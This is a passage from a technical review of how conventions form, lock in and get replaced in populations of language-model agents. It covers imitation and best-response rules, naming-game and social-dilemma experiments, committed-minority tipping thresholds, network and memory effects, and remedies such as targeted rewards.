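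The correlations between how often an agent copied and how much it earned have a similar problem, because other factors can raise both. On an easy landscape, agents find the peak sooner, so they earn more and also spend more rounds close together. The Bayesian programs were also set to stay at the peak once they had found it, which raises both numbers. With the default prompt, the correlation is biased downward, because all agents start at the centre and those that stay nearby count as copiers even if payoffs there are low. The low figure of 0.25 may be due as much to this shared start as to indifference to payoffs.

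Single decisions would give a more direct measure. In each round an agent has three neighbours with different latest payoffs, and its next guess lands near one of theirs, near its own last guess or somewhere else. If agents copy success, they should move towards the best-paid neighbour's guess more often than towards the worst-paid neighbour's. The comparison should include only rounds in which the neighbours' guesses are far apart and the agent's last guess is not already close to one of them. He and colleagues have published their data, so anyone can run this check without paying for new games.

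### When users copy each other's assistants

Sometimes the people who run the agents do the copying, as the 512 users do in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. Each user's set-up consists of a model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and an attitude, collective or selfish. For every combination of model, attitude and game, the model wrote 512 strategies in advance as short programs. The agents play these programs and never decide whom to copy.

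After each set of games, every user looks at one other user, chosen at random. With scores scaled from 0 to 1, the chance of adopting the other's set-up is 1/(1 + exp(own score − other's score)). The chance is 50% if the scores are equal, 52.5% if the other user is ahead by 0.1, and 47.5% if the other is behind by 0.1. With the largest possible gap, it is 73% or 27%. Each user's model and attitude also have a 0.25% chance each of changing at random in every generation. With 512 users, that averages between two and three random changes per generation.

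This rule is very different from "imitate the best". Most switches have little to do with success, and the gap in scores changes the chance of switching only slightly, in almost exact proportion to its size. The rule behaves like proportional imitation plus a lot of random copying. That would explain why raising the number of games behind each score from 4 to 16 changed the results very little, since playing more games does not change which action tends to spread under proportional imitation. Making users four times as sensitive to the gap did change the results, generally leaving fewer of them with the collective attitude.

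The users played three games, each lasting 20 rounds, in groups of 4 or 64:

- In the public goods game, players can pay 1 into a pot, which is doubled and shared equally.
- In the collective risk game, everyone receives 2 if at least half the group pays 1.
- In the common pool game, players harvest a stock that regrows, and restrained players take half as much as the others.

The table shows averages over 100 runs after 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0% at the worst total payoff the game allows and 100% at the best.

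| Game | Group size | Most common set-ups | Users with collective attitude | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | Gemini selfish 27%, Claude selfish 24% | 40% | 65% |
| Public goods | 64 | GPT selfish 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 4 | GPT selfish 38%, Claude selfish 31% | 18% | 57% |
| Collective risk | 64 | GPT selfish 80% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 4 | Gemini collective 43%, Gemini selfish 41% | 56% | 91% |
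| Common pool | 64 | Claude selfish 38%, GPT selfish 29% | 19% | 15% |

Selfish set-ups took over in large groups in all three games, partly because small groups are more likely to consist entirely of collective assistants, which do well together. If half the users have the collective attitude, one in 16 groups of four consists entirely of collective assistants, but almost no groups of 64 do. Group size also changes the payoffs. In the public goods game, a player who pays in 1 gets back 0.50 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64, so a contributor loses almost twice as much in the larger group.

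Only the collective risk game has an inferior convention in the sense used so far. If nobody in a group of 64 contributes, each player earns 1 per round, and a single player who contributed would lose 1 and gain nothing. If exactly 32 contribute, they earn 2 each and the rest earn 3. A contributor who stopped would save 1 but lose 2, so this outcome is also stable, and everyone earns more than when nobody contributes. The population ended with a welfare of 23%. Welfare would be 24% if nobody contributed, so the large groups had almost completely settled on the inferior convention.

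Copying helps to cause this. In the collective risk game, players who don't contribute earn more than those who do as long as the target is met, so copying success spreads non-contribution until the group misses the target. The running example doesn't have this problem, because all agents earn 1 when everyone plays P and there is nothing better to copy. Any rule that copies higher earners is therefore a poor fit for conventions that need agents to take different roles with unequal payoffs.

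These results describe what would happen if users copied in this way, but they are not evidence that users do, or that language-model agents would copy each other if left to themselves.

### Agents that only see their peers' results

Agents that see their peers' results may not copy those peers. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, simulated communities that fish from a shared lake. They ran the simulation with simple programmed agents and with language-model agents. Each programmed agent met a random peer and was more likely to copy its strategy the more the peer's payoff exceeded its own. The language-model agents read a description of how some of their peers had done and then made their own decisions, with no built-in copying step.

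Gupta and colleagues then removed parts of the model to see what helped the language-model communities survive. They measured survival as the number of rounds, up to 50, before the fish ran out or the first agent starved. Communities whose agents could neither see peers' results nor vote on a shared rule lasted 16 rounds on average. Seeing peers' results alone raised the average to about 18 rounds, and voting alone raised it to about 27. They suggest that agents may have imitated peers who did well in the short term by overfishing. The agents may equally have taken little notice of peers' results. Survival times cannot distinguish the two explanations, because both would lead to early collapse.

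Language-model agents that can read each other's strategies still copy them only occasionally. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), pairs of agents wrote programs to play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a game about collecting coins. After each of ten rounds, each agent could read the other's program and see the results before rewriting its own. A separate language model judged how each new program related to the opponent's last one. Only 9.9% of the new programs showed no reaction to the opponent's. Most reactions were defences or attempts to exploit a weakness, and direct imitation came mainly from agents instructed to be cooperative.

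Agents have good reason to counter an opponent's strategy instead of copying it, so this may understate how much they would copy a successful third party. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which types of agent would spread if each type's success determined its numbers. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mixture. As with the 512 users, the copying came from the calculation rather than from the agents.

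### Similar totals from different rules

Checking only whether a simulated population behaves like a real one overall is a risky substitute for these tests, as *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) shows. In the study, language-model agents played a networked Prisoner's Dilemma that more than a thousand people had played before. Agents saw their neighbours' last moves and payoffs, and the prompts called the two moves "green" and "brown" to make the models less likely to recognise the game.

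Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tested nine open-weight models on the same network and found very different levels of cooperation. They used Llama 4 for the remaining tests because its average was closest to the human one. As with people, Llama 4's cooperation fell early and then levelled off, and its level was about the same on a regular grid as on a network with hubs. Since they chose the model for its match to people on the grid, its average cooperation there is weak evidence that it behaves like people.

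Individual behaviour matched less well. On the grid, people cooperated in 37% of rounds on average and the agents in 29%, but people differed from each other much more, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points compared with 7 for the agents. In two of the four network settings, identical players who cooperate at random with the same fixed probability would match the human spread of cooperation rates more closely than the agents did.

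People were more likely to cooperate after seeing more neighbours do so, but on the grid, agents that had just defected cooperated less when more of their neighbours had cooperated. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players brought some of the totals closer to the human data but didn't make the agents respond to their neighbours as people did.

How agents react to their neighbours matters more for lock-in than their average behaviour. On the ring, best responders and imitators can start from the same mixture and end in opposite conventions, so a model that matches the agents' current average behaviour may still predict the wrong outcome after a change. The analysis concentrates on how agents reacted to their neighbours' moves. Because the agents also saw payoffs, researchers could use the same records to check whether agents moved towards the best-paid neighbour's choice.

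### Three situations that separate the rules

We can use the running example to test an agent's rule directly. Suppose an agent on a ring is currently playing R. It interacts with the agents next to it and sees two places in each direction. The tester describes the situation, including everyone's last action and score, and asks the agent for its next action. Three situations are enough to distinguish the main rules. The tested agent is in brackets, and the agents just out of view play the same action as the outermost ones shown.

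| Actions, in order round the ring | Scores, in the same order | Best response | Imitate the best | Follow the majority | Never change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P P [R] R R | 1, 0.5, [0.6], 0.7, 0.7 | R | P | R | R |
| R P [R] P R | 0.6, 0, [0.5], 0, 0.6 | P | R | R | R |
| P P [R] P P | 1, 0.5, [0.5], 0.5, 1 | P | P | P | R |

An agent that answers P, R, P is behaving as if it imitates the best. One that answers R, P, P is behaving like a best responder. (The majority column counts the agent's own action. Rational imitation, the cautious variant of imitate the best, gives the same answers as following the majority.)

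Agents' answers will be mixed, and some will depend on wording. A stronger test keeps all the actions the same and changes only the scores. In the top row, the tester could show half the agents a score of 1 for the P-player on the far left and the other half a score of 0.6. An agent that follows the majority should answer the same way in both cases, while an agent that copies the top scorer should switch from P to R. Scores that don't fit the payoff table could make a careful agent suspicious, so this version works best if the prompt leaves the table out. A separate run with the table included shows whether agents stop copying when they can calculate a best response.

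A tester needs roughly 100 independent answers to each version to detect a change from 40% to 60% choosing P, and about 400 to detect a change from 45% to 55%. Asking one model the same question 400 times does not provide 400 independent answers if it nearly always gives the same reply, as the guesses at the centre of the grid show. The tester should vary the wording, swap the names of the actions and reverse the list of neighbours. If the answers follow the name or the position in the list, the agent is not copying success.

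### Shared prompts and skills

On an open platform, agents may be able to install prompts or skills (packaged instructions for a task) that other agents have published. If a skill spreads quickly after earning a high score, installation counts alone can't show that agents chose it because of its score. Platforms often list popular items first, so agents may be choosing whatever is at the top, or human operators may be choosing for them. Agents that run on the same model may also write nearly identical prompts without having seen each other's.

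A platform operator can separate these explanations by showing some agents the scores and others only the descriptions, and shuffling the list for both groups. If agents copy success, high-scoring skills should spread faster among those that see the scores. Similar prompts are evidence of copying only if they share details that the model would not produce by itself, such as an unusual variable name or an error.

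The operator should also record which partners a skill's score came from. A skill for the new message format may score highly with agents that already use that format and fail with others. If an agent installs the skill because of its score and uninstalls it after a day of poor results, both copying and best response are at work on the platform, and a model of the population needs to include both.

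### Questions to settle before applying the theory

1. **Does copying depend on score?** The operator should change the displayed scores while keeping the actions fixed. If choices don't change, the results for imitate the best do not apply, and best response or majority-following is a better starting point for a simulation.

2. **Whose scores does the agent see?** The answer is whatever reaches the prompt, which may be much less than the agent could look up. If a tool returns only the top five of 400 agents, the agent sees the successes of a risky action and none of its failures. In that case it can't follow an averaging rule even if it tries to.

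3. **How many trials are behind each score?** The tester can show the same score once as the result of a single game and once as the average of a hundred. An agent that reacts equally to both will chase lucky results, so the number of games per copy has to protect it. If the agent discounts the single game, copying more often is less dangerous, but a lucky meeting of two P-players is also less likely to rescue a population from R.

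4. **How varied is the start?** Before any agent has seen another's results, the operator should ask each of them for a first action and count the different answers. If nearly all of them choose R, the operator has to supply the first P-players. Running several different models may help, but only if their first choices differ.

The answers can change when an operator replaces the model or edits the prompt, since one sentence was enough to change the outcome of the search experiment. It makes sense to repeat the test after each such change before relying on an old simulation of the population.

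## Measuring how firmly a convention holds, and replacing it

The most direct way to measure how hard it would be to move agents off a shared convention is to push a copy of the population towards the alternative, stop pushing, and see whether the copy stays there. An operator cannot work this out just from knowing which rule the agents follow.

### Push, then let go

The push comes from committed agents, which always play the same action whatever the others do. For the running example, the test would go as follows:

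1. Start a copy of the population in all-R.
2. Add agents that always play P, a few more at a time, until the ordinary agents switch.
3. Remove the committed agents.
4. Watch whether the ordinary agents keep P or go back to R.
5. Repeat the test from all-P, with agents committed to R.

If the ordinary agents keep the convention they were last pushed to, both conventions sustain themselves, and the number of agents needed in step 2 measures how firmly R holds. If they return to R, a temporary push will not help, and the operator has to change the payoffs, the network or the rule. If they leave R before anyone adds a committed agent, R was not locked in.

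De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, ran this test on opinions. Fifty copies of a language model each supported one of two opinions. One randomly chosen agent at a time saw what all the others supported and chose again. The agents had no memory, and the prompt included no payoffs. On a question about sex and gender, 35 committed agents moved the population to the opinion it did not favour, and the population stayed there after the committed agents left. On renewable energy versus fossil fuels, the population went back to its original opinion even after 225 committed agents had pushed it towards the other one.

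An operator can often predict the outcome from single answers, without running a population. Let *m* be the share of agents that support the first opinion minus the share that support the second. De Marzo and colleagues asked nine models about 100 pairs of opinions at different values of *m*. In almost all cases, one formula described how often an agent chose the first opinion:

½ + ½ tanh(β(*m* + *h*))

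Here β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and *h* measures its own preference. A population can get stuck in its disfavoured opinion if β is above 1 and *h* is small enough. At β = 2 the limit for *h* is about 0.27. An agent at that limit picks its favoured opinion 74% of the time when the others are evenly split, so a population can get stuck even when its agents have a fairly clear preference. For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell within the limit. When De Marzo and colleagues started populations with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side, the limit correctly separated the pairs that stayed there from those that recovered.

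The same formula can show whether P would last after a push. Suppose the payoffs make an agent equally likely to choose either action when 58% of the others play P. Then *h* is −0.17, and all-P can persist only if β is above about 1.6. At that value, an agent chooses P about 94% of the time when everyone else does, so P will not last if agents do so only 90% of the time.

The test population should be about as large as the real one. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that group size affects the outcome differently in different models, and that behaviour becomes predictable only above a critical size.

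### Agreeing on a name

Most research on conventions among language-model agents uses the naming game, a standard model of how a population comes to share a word. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 agents play it. In each interaction:

1. Chance picks two agents.
2. Each chooses a name from a list of ten letters, without knowing the other's choice.
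3. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't.
4. Each adds the result to its memory, which holds its last five games.

The prompt did not mention a population, and agents earned nothing for agreement across the whole group. Groups running each of the four models tested still settled on a single name, and with three of the models they did so within 15 population rounds. Groups of 200 agents and groups choosing among 26 letters also reached agreement.

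Some names became the convention much more often than others, even when individual agents had no preference between them. In a test with the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8% of the time with an empty memory and 56.3% of the time by their third game. The bias came from how the agents read their histories. After playing M against Q and then Q against M, an agent chose M next 85% of the time. When the letters in that history were swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Asking each agent for its first action, as the previous section recommended, would miss this bias, so a tester should also check what agents choose after short histories and the same histories with the letters swapped.

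### Do the models just remember the experiment?

The naming game appears in many published papers, so the models' training data may include descriptions of it. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, showed the game's rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether they recognised the game. Most identified it as a coordination game and said that the best move after a match is to repeat it. Many also predicted that play would converge. Barrie and Törnberg conclude that the agents may simply be reproducing a known result. They also object that the simulation makes agents keep the last name that matched, which by itself makes further matches more likely.

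Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) point out in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that the game appeared to the models to have only one opponent. The remembered advice for a two-player game is to stick with the first name that works. If every agent in a population did that, different pairs would hold on to different names, and the group would never agree. Recall also doesn't explain why committed agents can overturn an established name, or why Llama 3.1 groups sometimes abandoned one name for another with no committed agents present. The rule of keeping matched names treats all names alike, so it cannot produce a bias towards one of them.

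The reply is convincing on bias and tipping, but it doesn't settle how much of the agents' basic willingness to match comes from training. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, provides some evidence on both sides. Whether a model could name the experiment did not predict how it behaved. But conventions still formed in a version of the game that rewarded mismatches, which suggests that some agents match out of habit even when matching loses them points.

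The strength of the habit matters more to an operator than its source. Agents that match because they have read about coordination games will keep an old message format just as firmly as agents that worked it out themselves. But if agents ignore a change in payoffs out of habit, raising the reward for P may not make them switch.

### How many committed agents it takes

Flint Ashery and colleagues also measured how large a committed group had to be to overturn an established name. The required size ranged from 2% of the population (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which name was in place. For most models they counted only switches within 30 population rounds, so a smaller group might succeed given more time.

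Bin Tareaf's August 2026 comparison covered twelve open-weight models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Each group again had 24 agents, with ten names to choose from and a memory of five games. Ten of the twelve models formed conventions, and six did so within 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the test could detect one. Simple programmed agents playing the classical naming game take a median of 2,076 interactions.

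The speed came partly from the order of the list. All agents saw the ten names in the same order, and in the five fastest models with surviving records, agents matched on the first name listed in all of the first 20 interactions. Bin Tareaf then shuffled the list separately for each agent. Agents in those five models still agreed on a common name, but needed 75 to 129 interactions. So the agents shared a default, much like the search agents that all started at the centre of the grid, and the fixed order strengthened it.

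The table shows the smallest share of committed agents that overturned the convention in at least half the runs.

| Committed share | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2 |
| 30% | 2 |
| 40% | 3 |
| No switch at any share tested, up to 40% | 2 |
| No convention to overturn | 2 |
| Not tested | 1 |

In comparable experiments, groups of people switched at between 21% and 25%. The figures for models are coarse because Bin Tareaf tested only a few shares, so a model listed at 40% might have switched at 31%. The table indicates how widely thresholds vary, but none of its models is close to the strongest ones in use at the end of 2026, so an operator should measure the threshold of the actual system.

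### Network shape

In all these groups, any agent could meet any other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, studied networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. To make this feasible, they used tables of how four models respond to every possible memory of five games, instead of querying the models each time. The agents chose between two words, and the study used eleven such pairs.

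For three of the four models, agents reached agreement fastest when any two could meet and slowest on a random network where each had four partners. With one model and pair of words, agreement took twelve times as long on that network as when any two agents could meet. For that model, the difference mostly disappeared once agents had 16 partners. The network changed which word won in only two of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement.

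Sparse networks could also produce agreement where free mixing could not. Llama agents choosing between "young" and "old" never agreed when everyone could meet everyone, but always agreed on a random network where each agent had four fixed partners. Agreement disappeared again when Passaro and colleagues kept reshuffling the partners, so lasting partnerships were necessary, as in the earlier simulations where clusters of cooperators needed time to establish themselves.

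The placement of committed agents mattered more than the shape of the network. On a network of 10,000 agents with a few large hubs, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3% when they were the best-connected agents, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they were the least connected. When links were spread more evenly, the medians were 6%, 13% and 15%, respectively.

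Tests with free mixing can overstate how firmly a convention holds. When committed agents were placed at random, they had to make up 29% of a Phi-4 population to overturn the stronger of two conventions with free mixing, but only 13% on the sparse random network. For Llama, the required share rose from 24% to 31%.

Who meets whom can also depend on what the agents already do. In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (Saab and Abdallah, 2026), a controller paired ten agents running on four different models. When the agents remembered past games and the controller paired only those with similar preferences, 21 of 126 runs ended in agreement. This rose to 31 when the same active agents were given random partners, and to 78 when the same number of games was spread evenly over all ten agents. Without memory, no run with random partners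 ended in agreement.

### Memory and intermediate conventions

In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) varied how many past games an agent remembers. Groups of 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents played the naming game on the eight networks from the Mason and Watts search experiment, with memories of 2, 5 or 10 games. They did 432 runs of 1,600 interactions each. The table leaves out the results for a memory of 5 games.

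| | Remembers 2 games | Remembers 10 games |
|---|---|---|
| Short-path networks: interactions until settled | 419 | 615 |
| Clustered networks: interactions until settled | 926 | 190 |
| Short-path networks: matches at the end | 99.6% | 85.2% |
| Clustered networks: matches at the end | 94.2% | 89.1% |

Longer memory made clustered groups settle much sooner, but they settled on several local names instead of one shared name. On both kinds of network, longer memory left more names in use at the end. Agents that linked different parts of a network matched least often, because their memories held conflicting experiences.

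In the same study, the agents' choices fitted a rule of best response to their partners' recent choices better than a rule of repeating whatever had scored well for them. The agents never saw anyone else's score, so they could not copy the top scorer.

A population may also pass through a third convention on its way from one to another. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured the threshold for switching between every pair of eight conventions in four models. The threshold often differed greatly by direction. For one pair, a committed group of 3% was enough to cause the change one way, but the reverse change took more than 63%. An intermediate convention sometimes made a difficult change easier, but fewer than 10% of routes with one intermediate step needed less total commitment than the direct change. The population can also get stuck on the intermediate convention.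 When three conventions were available and the committed agents left early, the third took over in 3% to 13% of cases.

### What equal payoffs leave out

In the basic naming game, every name has the same payoff. The experiments therefore show entrenchment, meaning that a population keeps a convention, but they cannot show that it keeps an inferior one. None of the studies above reports a test in which one convention has a higher payoff than another. Flint Ashery and colleagues and Flint and colleagues both leave unequal payoffs to later work, and De Marzo and colleagues used no payoffs. Bin Tareaf shifted the payoff values in one version and rewarded mismatches in another, but does not describe a version that favours one name over the others.

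None of these studies separated how often agents update from how often they play. In the naming game, an agent makes a new choice every time it plays. The closest evidence comes from Passaro and colleagues, whose hubs played far more games than other agents in the same period. Hubs had typically played about eight times as many games as the least connected agents when each group first reached a given success rate, but they reached it only slightly earlier. The state of the whole population mattered more than how many games an agent had played.

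Memory length can stand in for the number of games behind each decision, and the running payoffs show what it might do when conventions are unequal. Suppose agents give the best response to the partners they remember, and everyone can meet everyone in a large population. A share *c* is committed to P. If *x* is the total share playing P, and *f*(*x*) is the chance that an agent's memory contains enough P-players to make P worthwhile, then *x* settles where *x* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*f*(*x*). Solving for the smallest *c* that carries the whole population gives:

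| Games remembered | Committed to P, to leave all-R | Committed to R, to leave all-P |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | any share |
| 5 | 17% | 17% |
| 10 | 28% | 19% |
| Unlimited | 58% | 42% |

With a memory of five, either action needs three of the five remembered partners, so R loses its advantage. With a memory of two, P needs both partners and R needs only one, which gives R a large advantage. Language-model agents also have their own biases, so these figures are a baseline for comparison, but they are a reason to test a small change in memory length before trying anything more demanding.

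### Moving a population to the better convention

An operator who controls every agent can switch them all to P at the same moment. The remedies below are for populations with many owners, and the right one depends on how the agents choose.

| Remedy | Works best when agents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Show scores from further away | copy the highest scorer | Lucky scores become visible too |
| Start P in one connected block | copy the highest scorer | Agents at the edge of the block earn less |
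| Pay agents that play P | copy scores that include the payment, or respond to payoffs | The payments, perhaps permanently |
| Recruit a committed minority | respond to what partners do | Committed agents earn little at first |
| Encourage more random trial | have few partners and copy widely | Errors lower everyone's payoff |

**Showing agents scores from further away** is the easiest way to replace a convention. On the ring, letting copiers see two places away instead of one makes a frozen block of P start growing. This has no effect if nobody plays P yet or if agents ignore scores, and each score must be based on enough games to filter out luck.

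**Introducing P in one connected block** fills the first of those gaps. On that ring, three adjacent agents are enough, whereas three scattered ones would each earn 0 and soon abandon P. If agents chose best responses instead of copying, even a larger block would gradually shrink. A dispatcher can protect the block by pairing P-players mainly with each other. Saab and Abdallah's results show that such pairing can keep groups apart, which is useful while P is becoming established but harmful if it continues. Slow-selecting groups, described earlier for networks in training, could give a block similar protection.

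**Rewarding selected agents** has the best theoretical support. In *Control of Asynchronous Imitation Dynamics on Networks*, Riehl, Ramazi and Cao (2017) studied opponent-coordinating agents, like those in the running example, that copy their highest-earning partner, revise one at a time and make no errors. If the population has stopped changing when the rewards for playing P begin, no agent will give up P afterwards, and the final state does not depend on the order in which agents revise. An operator can therefore find the smallest sufficient reward by simulating different amounts, once each.

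The rewards make P-players look successful to their neighbours, so at least one agent must already play P, and the payment must count towards the visible score. In simulations by Riehl and colleagues, the average reward needed was 0.090 when they chose recipients at random. It was 0.046 when they chose the agents with the most partners, and also when they chose those who would convert the most neighbours per unit of reward. On networks of 20 agents, this last method needed 0.064, and the best possible choice needed 0.063. Neither convention was better on average in these simulations, so the savings from choosing recipients well are more informative than the amounts.

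On the frozen ring, the border P-player earns 0.5 and has to beat an R-player earning 0.7, so it needs a bonus of a little over 0.2 per game. Suppose 100 agents all revise in every round and three adjacent ones play P. Giving this bonus to every P-player until P fills the ring takes about 1,000 points, compared with about 40 if only the two P-players at the current ends of the growing block receive it. Once everyone plays P, the population earns 60 points more per round than it did with R, so it recovers the 40 points in less than one round.

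If the agents are best responders, paying every P-player a little over 0.1 per game is enough, because P then becomes the risk-dominant action and spreads by itself. But when the payments stop, R is risk-dominant again and will gradually return after a few errors, so the operator would have to pay permanently.

**A committed minority** needs no visible scores, so it suits agents that respond to their partners, as the naming-game agents seem to. If agents remember five games, 17 in 100 must be committed, by the calculation above. Each committed agent earns about 0.16 per game at first, compared with 0.7 under all-R, and recovers the loss as others join. Owners of the best-connected agents are the most valuable recruits, and an operator should watch those agents for unwanted pushes in the other direction for the same reason. The committed agents can usually leave before the change is complete.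 In the study by Flint and colleagues, leaving early shortened the effort in 66% to 84% of the cases where a direct change was possible, but the population can end up with a third convention if they leave too early.

**More random trial** is easy to introduce but hard to direct. In the ring of 100 copiers who play neighbours one place away and see those up to two places away, raising the chance of a wrong action from 1% to 5% cuts the average wait for three adjacent P-players from 10,000 rounds to about 80. While R is in place, the extra errors lower the average payoff from about 0.69 to 0.66. If they continue after P has taken over, the average is 0.93 instead of 0.985, so the operator should reduce them again once P is established. In a large population where everyone meets everyone and scores average over many games, the same increase would achieve nothing, because more than half the agents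 would still have to err at once.
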